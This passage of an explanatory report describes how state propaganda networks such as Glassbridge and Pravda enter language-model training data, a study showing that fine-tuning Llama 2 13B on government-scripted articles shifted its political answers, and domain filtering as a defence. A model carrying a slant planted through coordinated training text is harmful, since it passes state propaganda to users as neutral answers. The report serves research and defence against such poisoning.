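Some propaganda never reaches Common Crawl's archive because of how its publishers build their websites. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Many of its sites load articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archived pages are empty. Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases, which do not need JavaScript. Llama reproduced one of these, an announcement of a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word.

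Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can learn a political slant from coordinated text. They trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese documents and then asked it political questions in Chinese. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The effect was smaller with other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and smaller still with random Chinese web pages, so the language alone does not explain it.

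Commercial models were probably trained on such articles too. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These results make it plausible that a model could also learn from Pravda, but they don't show how large the effect would be, because the researchers trained Llama on a concentrated set of articles, while developers mix such material with far more text from other sources.

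### Blocking the network

Developers can block known Pravda sites from both search results and training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual language model, removed domains under EU sanctions from the training data, including the Pravda network. The model's developers knew of no earlier language model whose training data had been filtered for Russian state propaganda in this way.

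A list of domains needs constant updating because, as NewsGuard points out, the network keeps adding new ones. The network's claims can also enter a corpus through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X.

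A similarity graph could help keep the list up to date. A search like the one by Waight and colleagues could start from known Pravda pages, and a new site that shared most of its articles with them would become a candidate for blocking. Someone would then have to check who runs the site, because the search would also find the Russian outlets that Pravda copies and the fact-checkers who quote its articles to refute them.
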